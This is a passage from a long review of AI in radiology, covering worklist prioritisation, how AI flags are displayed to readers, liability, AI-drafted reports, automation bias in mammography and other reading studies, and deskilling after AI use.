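The maximum wait delayed these patients by three minutes on average but removed about two-thirds of the increase in the longest turnaround. Making the software more sensitive, so that it missed only 5% of pneumothoraces, raised the longest turnaround to 1,293 minutes, probably because the extra false flags kept the few missed patients at the back of the queue. Each longest turnaround comes from a single case, so small differences between them mean little. If the maximum wait is too short, most scans will reach it and the queue will return to order of arrival.

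A hospital can also cap the share of scans that the software flags. In the two-class formulas, unflagged scans wait 1 / (1 − *r*₁) times as long as they would without AI. If their wait is to grow by less than 10%, flagged scans must take up no more than 9% of the radiologist's time. In the ten-scans-an-hour example, that means flagging at most 11% of scans, so the software would need a specificity of about 98% at the same sensitivity. The hospital should enforce the cap by choosing a stricter operating point rather than a fixed hourly quota, because a quota could leave a real haemorrhage unflagged if earlier false flags had used it up.

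The cap matters less if the condition the software looks for is rare in the queue as a whole. In Chicago, the radiologists who read the lung scans also read many other kinds of examination, and judging from the model's inputs, the software flagged only about one in 200 of all the examinations they read. At that rate, moving a flagged patient to the front of the queue causes almost no delay for anyone else.

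The referring doctor's judgement is the main protection for patients with urgent conditions that no device covers. A doctor who suspects a subarachnoid haemorrhage from the symptoms can mark the request as urgent, and the worklist should give that request at least the same priority as an AI flag. Before adding another device, a hospital can enter its own scan numbers and staffing into the FDA team's free simulation software to see which patients would wait longer.

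Flags for a second look at a finished report need a separate queue, unless they concern an emergency. Suppose the radiologist in the ten-scans-an-hour example also gets one five-minute second look every hour. If second looks get the same priority as flagged scans, unflagged scans wait 72 minutes on average, up from 29. If the radiologist does second looks only when no new scans are waiting, unflagged scans wait 32 minutes and second looks wait about five and a half hours. That delay is acceptable for a screening mammogram whose result has not yet gone out. With two second looks an hour, the work would fill the radiologist's whole day and the backlog would keep growing, so the hospital would need to give some of it to someone else.

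## Showing a flag to the reader

A hospital that uses AI to flag cases has to decide whether the reader sees the flag before or after forming an opinion, whether it appears as a box, a score or a coloured map, and whether it stays in the patient's file. These choices can change the reader's decision. Much of the evidence comes from small experiments in which researchers deliberately made some AI results wrong to control which errors the readers saw.

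### Before or after the reader's own decision

A reader who sees the flag late can form an independent opinion first, but may still abandon it. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan compared early and late AI advice in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026). AuntMinnieEurope describes the experiment in *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, in three sessions at least a month apart: first without AI, then with an AI rating of how suspicious each mammogram looked, and finally with the rating and a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the software. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category, making them wrong but still plausible.

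With 60 altered ratings and six readers, each AI session produced 360 readings with wrong advice. In half of these, the radiologists saw the AI rating before making their own decision, and in the other half they saw it afterwards:

| Wrong advice followed | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI shown second | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

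The order made almost no difference, which counts against the expectation that an initial unaided reading protects against bad advice. But the two rows measure slightly different things. When AI came second, radiologists who followed it gave up a correct answer, whereas when it came first, some might have chosen the wrong category anyway, since it was only one step from the right one. The table therefore can't show which order leads to fewer errors overall.

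A better argument for a late flag is that the reader searches the whole image before learning what the software found, so they can't take a missing mark as a sign that the image is clear. A late flag also takes little time if it appears only when the reader and software disagree. In PRAIM, the safety net produced alerts for fewer than 1% of the women whose mammograms a radiologist read with AI.

### Heatmaps

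In the Milan experiment, radiologists followed wrong AI advice about half as often when it came with a heatmap. The effect was smaller after statistical adjustment. The odds ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.56 when the AI advice came first, and from 0.41 to 0.61 when it came second. The least experienced readers benefited most. With AI first, they followed 41.7% of the wrong ratings without heatmaps and 20.0% with them, although each experience level had only two readers.

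Heatmaps may help less in a clinic, for two reasons. First, the heatmap session came last, so the radiologists had already read each mammogram twice and may have learned to distrust the ratings. Second, the researchers created the errors by changing the ratings. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered software, a reader could have noticed that the heatmap and the rating did not match. When software makes a genuine mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may look convincing.

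AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a less encouraging experiment by Jabbour's team. Clinicians who saw predictions from a systematically biased model were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Heatmaps may be worth offering to readers who want them, but a hospital shouldn't count on them to expose the software's mistakes.

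### Boxes

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested boxes and record-keeping together without using a real AI. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, every X-ray came with a "normal" or "abnormal" label, which the experimenter also read aloud.

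The researchers had chosen these labels themselves. They made 78 correct and 12 wrong, calling four cancers normal and eight cancer-free X-rays abnormal. All three sessions used the same labels but presented them differently. In one session the radiologists believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another they believed it would not. In the third, they believed it would stay, and a box outlined the suspicious area on every X-ray labeled "abnormal".

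One radiologist guessed that the experiment was about readers' behaviour, so the analysis covers the other five. On the 12 X-rays with wrong labels, their error rates were as follows (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) |
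| Result kept, with box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

Wrong labels clearly led these radiologists to make mistakes, but the differences between the three presentations are much less certain. With five readers, the four missed cancers gave only 20 readings per session and the eight false alarms gave 40, so each difference is one to three readings.

In the session with boxes, the radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that the AI had called normal (p = 0.04), even though those X-rays had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the readers effort, which they could then put into the unmarked ones. Practice is at least as good an explanation, since the box session always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time. In their key points, Bernstein and colleagues also say that boxes reduced false alarms, but that difference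 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). When the AI was right about a cancer, radiologists agreed with it more often if it drew a box (p < 0.001).

Eye tracking gives some idea of how boxes affect a reader's search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers placed the boxes to imitate software with 80% sensitivity and specificity. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

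All three radiologists read the X-rays with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. They may have spent more time and searched more widely with boxes because the images were new to them. Reading order is a poor explanation for their reaching the lesion sooner with boxes, because practice should have made them faster in the second session. In mammography, the wider search may not occur. Matsumoto and colleagues report in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* that 12 radiologists looked longer at lesions with AI support but covered less of the breast.

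Wrong or missing boxes affected the three chest radiologists very differently. On 12 X-rays with a nodule but no box, one radiologist's accuracy was 66.7% without the AI display and 16.7% with it, while the other two did slightly better with it. On 12 normal X-rays with a false box, the same radiologist dropped from 58.3% to 16.7%, and the others dropped from 100% to 91.7% and 83.3%. That radiologist was also the fastest, typically spending five seconds per image with boxes, compared with 13 to 15 seconds for the others. Three readers are too few to establish a link between speed and over-reliance, but their results show how an average can hide one reader's trouble with a display.

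Boxes may be more useful to doctors outside the radiology department. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study by Susanne Gaube in which AI annotations significantly improved how well internal medicine and emergency doctors read chest X-rays but helped radiologists only a little.

### Scores, earlier images and the number of marks

A score lets readers tell a strong suspicion from a borderline one, but it is easy to misread. In the first MASAI analysis, radiologists found cancer in only about one in 14 women with the top score of 10. Displaying "10 out of 10" suggests far more certainty than that, so it would be better to show how many past flags with that score proved to be cancer.

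A numerical risk estimate can also affect what doctors do about a finding they have judged correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assessed breast images with AI estimates that were sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where the estimate was wrong but the residents had chosen the right category of suspicion, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A programme that tests these estimates should therefore look at recalls and biopsies as well as readers' ratings.

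Readers also want to compare a marked area with earlier images. The GEMINI panels' most common reason for dismissing a flag was that the breast had not changed, so showing the same area on the previous mammogram would save reviewers from finding it themselves. Some newer software also analyzes the earlier scan, including the models in Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*. A display should show whether the software did this, because a lack of change is a better reason to dismiss a flag if the software hadn't already taken the earlier scan into account.

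Every extra mark takes time to check. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford argues in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which detections are real. Mammograms with four or more AI prompts took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 for those with none, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Images with many prompts may take longer partly because they are more complicated. Extra marks can also distract readers from a correct one, as may have happened with some of the cancers that the London arbitrators dismissed.

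### Interruptions and the name on the flag

The best time to interrupt a reader is at a natural break. PRAIM's safety net showed its alerts at such a break, so they delayed the next case without disturbing the search. Readers accepted 48% of the alerts, which suggests that they considered them. Savage's haemorrhage pop-ups show that an alert can interrupt a reader without helping.

The flag should also be labelled as AI-generated. The disclosure result from Sossavi's reader study weakly supports this. Adding the product's name and version is easy and makes it possible to trace errors to a particular update.

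### The permanent record and the jury

Radiologists in Bernstein's study raised more false alarms when they believed the AI result would stay in the file than when they believed it would not (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, but that difference could be due to chance. Contradicting the AI may feel riskier when the disagreement is on record. The experiment involved no real patients or lawsuits, so the effect could be larger in practice. Deleting the results would remove that pressure, but the hospital would lose the evidence it needs to investigate errors.

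Some of the same researchers have studied how jurors judge such disagreements. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about an invented patient with a brain haemorrhage. AI correctly flagged the CT scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI result, and in the other, once before seeing it and once after.

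Among mock jurors, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided against the radiologist who read the images once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%), still more than half, sided against the one who read them twice. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33 percentage points for the difference. The effect is large, but real jurors hear lawyers' arguments and deliberate together.

It is also unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the disease too, as AJMC (2026) points out. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that, in an earlier experiment with the same invented case, mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. They were also more lenient when they knew the software's error rates.

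These attitudes give radiologists a reason to follow flags they don't believe. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, notes that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes two readings as a trade-off between time and legal risk that each practice must settle. The trade-off is milder if the system saves the first decision automatically and the reader looks again only at flagged cases. But jurors might give less weight to a quick look at one box than to the second reading in the experiment. A workflow that protects radiologists in court also may not protect patients, since showing AI second had no clear advantage in Milan.

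### When AI drafts the whole report

A reader has only one suspicion to check when reviewing a flag, but has to check statements about every part of the scan when reviewing an AI-drafted report, and also notice what the draft leaves out. At one American radiology group, AI had already drafted reports for nearly eight million examinations under a research protocol by 22 October 2026, according to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*.

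Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, had eight trainees and students report 35 chest X-rays in three ways. The team measured agreement with a panel of six experts using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Method | Agreement (kappa) | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.58 | 88 |
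| Blank template | 0.60 | 37 |
| Template filled in by AI | 0.71 | 25 |
| AI alone | 0.81 | – |

The AI draft helped the readers, but on average their edits moved it further from the experts' judgement. This AI was trained on X-rays and reports from the same hospital, an advantage it would lose elsewhere, and experienced radiologists might have made better edits. Most of the time saved came from the template. Morton reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that drafts made documentation 15.5% more efficient in ordinary practice at Northwestern University, without reducing accuracy.

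Aidoc released preliminary results for its drafting software, First Read, in late November 2026. Independent specialists reviewed more than 20,000 reports without knowing which radiologists had used it. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), they found clinically important discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. The rates for chest X-ray reports were 3.3% and 4.8%. That is one fewer report with a discrepancy for every 50 CT scans or about 67 chest X-rays.

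Reviewing finished reports is a good test because they include the radiologist's edits. But unless cases were randomly assigned to get a draft, those with drafts may have differed from those without in other ways. A reviewer who starts from the report may also overlook whatever it leaves out.

*RadMatch* (2026) tested unedited drafts and found that most CT models did worse than a stock "normal" report written without looking at the scan. Those models reported more unsupported findings than correct ones. Several chest X-ray models did better than the stock report. These results are compatible with Aidoc's, since products differ and radiologists can remove false statements. A hospital considering such a product should compare the raw draft, the edited report and a report written without AI to see whether the draft helps its radiologists and whether their edits improve it.

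*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) recommends a more cautious design: the software writes its conclusions from findings that the radiologist has confirmed or that link to evidence, and labels the source of each statement. Radiologists could instead record their own findings first and then see only where the draft differs. This turns the draft back into a set of flags, but loses much of the time the draft would save.

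### A specification for one flag

The specification below is for a screening mammogram that a reader has just judged normal and AI finds suspicious:

| Field | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the reader's decision, before the woman gets her result | Judgement, as neither order was clearly better in Milan |
| Location | A box that the reader can hide | Evidence, from small studies |
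| Number of marks | Two at most, the more suspicious first | Judgement |
| Strength | Share of past local flags with a similar score that proved to be cancer | Judgement |
| Heatmap | Hidden unless the reader asks for it | Judgement, as the evidence conflicts |
| Earlier images | The same area on the previous mammogram | Judgement, informed by readers' reasons for dismissing flags |
| Interruption | The reader must accept or reject the flag before moving on | Judgement; PRAIM did this but did not test alternatives |
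| Source | "AI", with the product and version | Weak evidence for naming the source; judgement on the rest |
| Reader's answer | Accept or reject, with a reason from a short list | Judgement |
| Record | First decision, flag and final decision, with the software's error rates | Judgement on what to keep; evidence from mock juries on error rates |
| No flag | Show nothing, and never the word "normal" | Judgement, supported by evidence that wrong "normal" labels cause misses |

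*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* also recommends recording both decisions and the AI result, to show how often AI leads readers to change a right answer to a wrong one. Readers' reasons can show that AI influenced them even when their decision stayed the same. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents whose confidence rose or fell without a change in their rating mostly said they trusted the AI over their own first judgement.

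Emergencies need different timing. If software detects a possible brain haemorrhage, it should move the unread scan up the worklist at once, but it can hide the box marking the location until the radiologist has recorded a first impression. The radiologist may guess from the scan's position in the worklist that AI has flagged it, but will still have to search the whole scan without knowing where the box is.

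## Over-reliance on AI and dismissal of correct flags

Even when a flag is well designed, readers can follow the software when their own judgement was better, which is automation bias, or ignore it when it was right. Five radiology societies call the second error algorithmic aversion in their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. One reader can make both errors in a single session, so a study has to count them separately.

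### Measuring four responses

The best data for this are paired decisions, in which each reader judges the same cases once without AI and once with it. Four kinds of pair matter most:

| Response | Kind of case | Decision without AI | Decision with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a false flag | Healthy, flagged | Normal | Recall |
| Rejecting a false flag | Healthy, flagged | Normal | Normal |
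| Reassured by silence | Cancer, not flagged | Recall | Normal |
| Rejecting a true flag | Cancer, flagged | Normal | Normal |

Each rate is the number of pairs in its row divided by the number of all pairs with the same kind of case and the same unaided decision. Suppose a reader working alone recalls ten women whose cancers the software missed, but passes four of them as normal when using the software. The rate of reassurance by silence is then 40%.

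Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because readers are not perfectly consistent. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three Swedish radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without it, and recalled 16 that they had missed without it. If ordinary inconsistency produced equal numbers of new misses and new recalls, AI caused between 23 and 39 of the new misses. A second session without AI would have narrowed that range.

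It is tempting to replace the four rates with a single measure of trust, the share of cases in which reader and software agree. An invented example of 1,000 women shows the problem:

| | Women | Recalled by reader A | Recalled by reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, flagged | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Cancer, not flagged | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Healthy, flagged | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 930 | 0 | 0 |

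Both readers agree with the software in 948 cases and raise ten false alarms, but A finds all ten cancers and B finds six. Equal agreement rates may hide differences in practice too. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's image of a suspected lung clot. Those who did so for 8% of alerts and those who did so for 45% both agreed with 81% of positive flags. The first group may have been ignoring alerts and the second checking them carefully.

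### When the software misses the cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, July 2026) reports a University of Nottingham experiment on how AI errors affect experienced screening readers. Ten NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. They first worked without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with Lunit's software, which marked every region it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

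In 14 of the cases, the software had missed a cancer. Readers' median sensitivity for these fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to between five and six. In another 14 cases, the software had marked a healthy woman's mammogram. Median specificity for these rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, or from three women cleared to between five and six.

The second result is surprising, because false flags ought to cause false alarms. One of the study's images, which AuntMinnie reproduces, suggests an explanation. It shows a normal mammogram on which the software drew three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when reading without AI, but only two did when using it. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance, in which case a low-scoring mark can have much the same effect as no mark.

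Another possibility is that readers recalled fewer women in the second round regardless of what the software showed. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, and readers who had recalled 11 of 14 healthy women could easily have become stricter. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also put the unaided session first and found the same pattern, with sensitivity falling from 81% to 75% and specificity rising from 67% to 86%. A loss of 32 percentage points seems too large for practice alone to explain, but only randomising the order of the sessions could show how much of it AI caused.

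Reports of the eye-tracking results disagree. According to AuntMinnie's article, readers' fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) were shorter when AI had missed a cancer. Taib and colleagues' abstract instead reports shorter fixations for false flags, at 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. For missed cancers, it reports fewer fixations, at 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the team's description of a "quicker, more superficial review" of false flags.

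These differences are very small. A 6% fall in the rate of fixations can hardly explain the loss of nearly half the cancers, so some readers probably looked at a cancer and decided it was harmless. A narrower search isn't always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, the 12 radiologists looked at less of the breast with AI and became more accurate.

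Older evidence from computer-aided detection supports the Nottingham result and avoids the problem of reading order. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers judged 60 mammograms with CAD, and 19 others judged the same mammograms without it. CAD's output was wrong for half of the 30 cancers. Sensitivity was lower in the group with CAD, especially for cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly. *The message matters* cites several later experiments in which people also missed more cancers when CAD failed than when they had no CAD.

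### Wrong advice and experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for breast findings, after seeing a suggested category that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

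| Mammograms rated correctly | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience helped these readers resist wrong suggestions, but even they were wrong more often than right when given one.

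However, the gap between the columns overstates the harm. Nobody read the mammograms without AI, so part of the gap comes from correct suggestions raising accuracy in the first column. The two groups of mammograms may also have differed in difficulty, and a wrong BI-RADS category does not always lead to a wrong recall decision.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain MRI scans both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In each session, they read half the scans with AI and half without, so practice should have affected both conditions about equally. On ten of the scans, the software had wrongly marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm.

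Without AI, three trainees rated the spots that the AI had falsely marked "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, they gave that rating in 7, and the number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended rose from 9 to 21. Three experienced neuroradiologists gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. But the trainees also gained most from correct flags. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while the neuroradiologists, already at 94%, had little room to improve.

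The trainees were willing to follow the AI, and therefore did better when its flags were true and worse when they were false. Kim's team chose the scans for their true and false flags rather than for aneurysms the software had missed, so the study provides little evidence about whether readers are reassured when the software flags nothing. Many of the readers assumed that a commercial product would have high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss.

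### Dismissing correct flags

It is harder to notice when a reader rejects a correct flag, because the patient gets the same normal result she would have had without AI. In the largest set of examples, the London arbitrators overruled AI flags for 93 women who had cancer.

Readers may hold AI to a stricter standard than they hold their colleagues to. Sossavi and colleagues report that second readers in the Strasbourg experiment dismissed 13 correct AI marks. The paper's table of all 1,760 readings, which pools AI and human first readers, also shows 13 cancers that the first reader correctly marked and the second reader dismissed. If both figures are right, second readers never dismissed a cancer that a human first reader had marked.

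Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies suggests one reason readers dismiss correct flags in an interview with Knowable Magazine. AI sometimes makes obvious mistakes that no radiologist would make, and a reader who sees one may conclude that the software isn't very good and ignore its better flags, even if its average accuracy is excellent.

### Why experience is a poor guide

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. The study measured how AI changed the accuracy of 140 radiologists on 324 chest X-ray cases. Readers gave the probability of each abnormality from 0 to 100, and their error was the distance from an expert estimate. AI reduced one radiologist's average error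 by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. This doesn't support giving AI mainly to experienced readers, which the much smaller studies by Dratsch and Kim suggest because those readers are harder to mislead.

The results are compatible if experienced readers resist AI in general. They would then reject more false flags but also more true ones, and the two effects could cancel out in overall accuracy. There is some support for this in pathology, where *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) found that more experienced experts relied less on AI when estimating the share of tumour cells in an image. Wrong advice overturned correct first judgements at a rate of 7%, but AI still improved performance overall.

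In Yu and colleagues' study, weaker readers did not reliably gain more from AI than stronger ones. The researchers measured unaided skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another, because a radiologist who has an unlucky run of cases without AI will probably do better on the same cases the second time, with or without help. When they used the same cases for both measurements, they found a strong but false link between low skill and greater benefit.

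The same problem may affect *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo et al., 2013), an influential reanalysis of CAD data. CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less accurate readers on easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best readers on difficult ones. The reanalysis identified the best readers retrospectively, so part of their apparent loss could be due to earlier good luck that did not recur.

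Readers also differ in how they combine the AI's opinion with their own. In a related experiment by Agarwal and colleagues with 227 radiologists, AI predictions did not improve performance on average. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

The overlap matters because two opinions based on the same evidence are worth little more than one. Suppose the chance of pneumonia is 50% before anyone looks at an X-ray. A shadow then makes the radiologist 80% sure, or four to one, and the software gives the same estimate. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 4 × 4 = 16 to one, or 94%, but if both are responding to the same shadow, the probability is still 80%.

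People who give AI too little weight on average can still make serious mistakes by following it. In Yu's data, AI predictions that were off by less than 20 points reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points, while the few that were off by more than 80 points increased it by 17 points.

Readers are also easier to influence when they are undecided about a case. In Al-Bazzaz's study, readers in one position dropped 30% of their mildest suspicions after seeing the AI output, and readers in the other dropped 48%. They dropped only 2 of 106 (2%) and 5 of 50 (10%) of their stronger suspicions, respectively. Readers probably differ in how often they are undecided.

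Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected 30% of lung-clot flags in the first year of use and 12% by the second. The radiologists may have learned that the flags were reliable, or they may have become less critical, and agreement data alone can't show which. Experience had no clear relationship with agreement in this study either.

### At a realistic error rate

The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 Nottingham cases and 12 of Dratsch's last 40. Real software is wrong far less often, so the experiments could overstate the problem. ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial of 55,581 women, makes it possible to estimate the effect of this difference. The two radiologists and the AI together found 269 cancers. The AI missed 23 of these (9%), compared with 14 of 40 in Nottingham, and found 19 that both radiologists missed.

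Suppose the radiologists had seen the AI's marks while reading. They might then have lost some of the 23 through misplaced reassurance, but gained some of the 19. In Nottingham, the median number of AI-missed cancers that readers found fell by 45%. The table gives the net change in cancers found at that rate and at two others, compared with the 250 that the radiologists found without AI:

| | 20% of the 23 lost | 45% lost | All lost |
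|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 true flags accepted | +14 | +9 | −4 |
| 10 of the 19 accepted | +5 | 0 | −13 |

At the Nottingham rate, AI does more good than harm if readers accept more than about ten of the 19 true flags. That rate is probably too pessimistic for double reading, since a cancer that both radiologists would have seen is missed only if both are reassured. But readers may be less prepared for rarer errors, so a low error rate could make each miss more dangerous. The calculation leaves out interval cancers.

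False flags are a bigger risk numerically. In Stockholm, the AI alone flagged about 1,880 women in whom the trial found no cancer, and the consensus discussion recalled only 68 of them. Kim's trainees recommended follow-up for falsely marked spots 40 percentage points more often with AI than without it. If screening readers accepted 40% of false flags, they would recall about 750 more healthy women, an increase of nearly half over the 1,629 women recalled without AI.

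MASAI provides a check on these estimates because its radiologists could see AI scores and marks. If false reassurance had outweighed the benefit, interval cancers should have increased. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without. Interval cancers that were larger than two centimetres or had grown into nearby tissue numbered 38 with AI and 48 without. The trial was too small to establish a reduction, but its results make a large net harm unlikely. Some women may still have been worse off because the software missed their cancer, but a trial can't identify them, since nobody read their mammograms both with and without AI.

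### What might help

Many experts recommend that readers form their own judgement before looking at the AI result. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the cheapest protection available, but that is one expert's opinion. The best time to show the AI result is still unknown. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jessie Gommers's team is comparing AI support that appears as soon as the examination opens with support that appears only on request. It is still worth recording the reader's first decision, because a hospital needs paired decisions, from before and after seeing the AI result, to measure the four responses in daily work.

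Changing the software's operating point would probably affect readers, though not always for the better. In Al-Bazzaz's study, radiologists using AI moved towards the software's balance of 69% sensitivity and 96% specificity, so more sensitive software might make readers more sensitive. Taib and colleagues recommend settings that reduce missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false flags, but they also advise against showing more marks because extra marks slow readers down. A hospital usually can't do both with the same algorithm, because a lower threshold produces more marks. No trial has yet compared thresholds by their effect on automation bias.

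Training readers on the software's typical errors is sensible, but there is little direct evidence that it works. Kottler argues that radiologists need more than an overall accuracy figure and should know when a product is likely to fail, for instance if the patient moved during the scan. More than a quarter of doctors in a 2026 American Medical Association survey had received no training in AI. All four second readers in Sossavi's study received a one-page summary of the software's common failures, so the study can't show whether the summary helped.

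Another proposal is for the software to report how uncertain it is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes such a system from the December 2026 RSNA conference, with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%. These figures measure accuracy, not whether readers resisted wrong advice. The negative predictive value is also far below the 99% or so expected in ordinary screening, so the test set must have contained many cancers.

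Feedback should work better if it separates the four responses. Kottler suggests speaking to any radiologist who accepts 99% of results from software that is only 95% accurate. That would catch extreme deference but would not distinguish readers A and B in the invented example. Pesapane recommends a one-line note each time reader and software disagree. These notes would give a department its own record of the software's failures, but would not include cancers that both reader and software missed.

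Planting test cases is the most direct way to measure, during ordinary work, how often readers miss cancers because the AI did not flag them. Airport security services already insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage to keep screeners alert. At Stockholm's rate, a reader who sees 5,000 mammograms a year would meet only about two cancers that AI misses and a radiologist can find, too few to learn from or measure. Twenty planted cancers a year, half shown with the AI output and half without, would still be too few to judge one reader but enough for a rough estimate across a team. The system would have to remove the planted cases before anyone contacted a patient. Nobody has shown that planted cases reduce automation bias in mammography.

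### Losing the skill to read alone

Over-reliance could also leave readers less able to work without AI. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

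The study did not randomise doctors to use AI, so something else may explain the result. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI was introduced, which could have left doctors tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have picked up a habit of waiting for the software's alerts, which they might unlearn just as quickly.

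The risk that radiologists lose skill by relying on AI depends on how it is used. If AI replaces the second reader or checks readers' work afterwards, the remaining readers still read every mammogram unaided. Readers who always have AI marks on the screen get no practice at this, and trainees may never develop the skill. A programme that uses AI as a reading aid could turn it off for randomly chosen sessions and compare each reader's unaided results from year to year.

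## Fatigue, workload and too many flags

A reader's accuracy can also change within a day. Three separate effects contribute to these changes, and each predicts different errors, though people tend to call them all fatigue.

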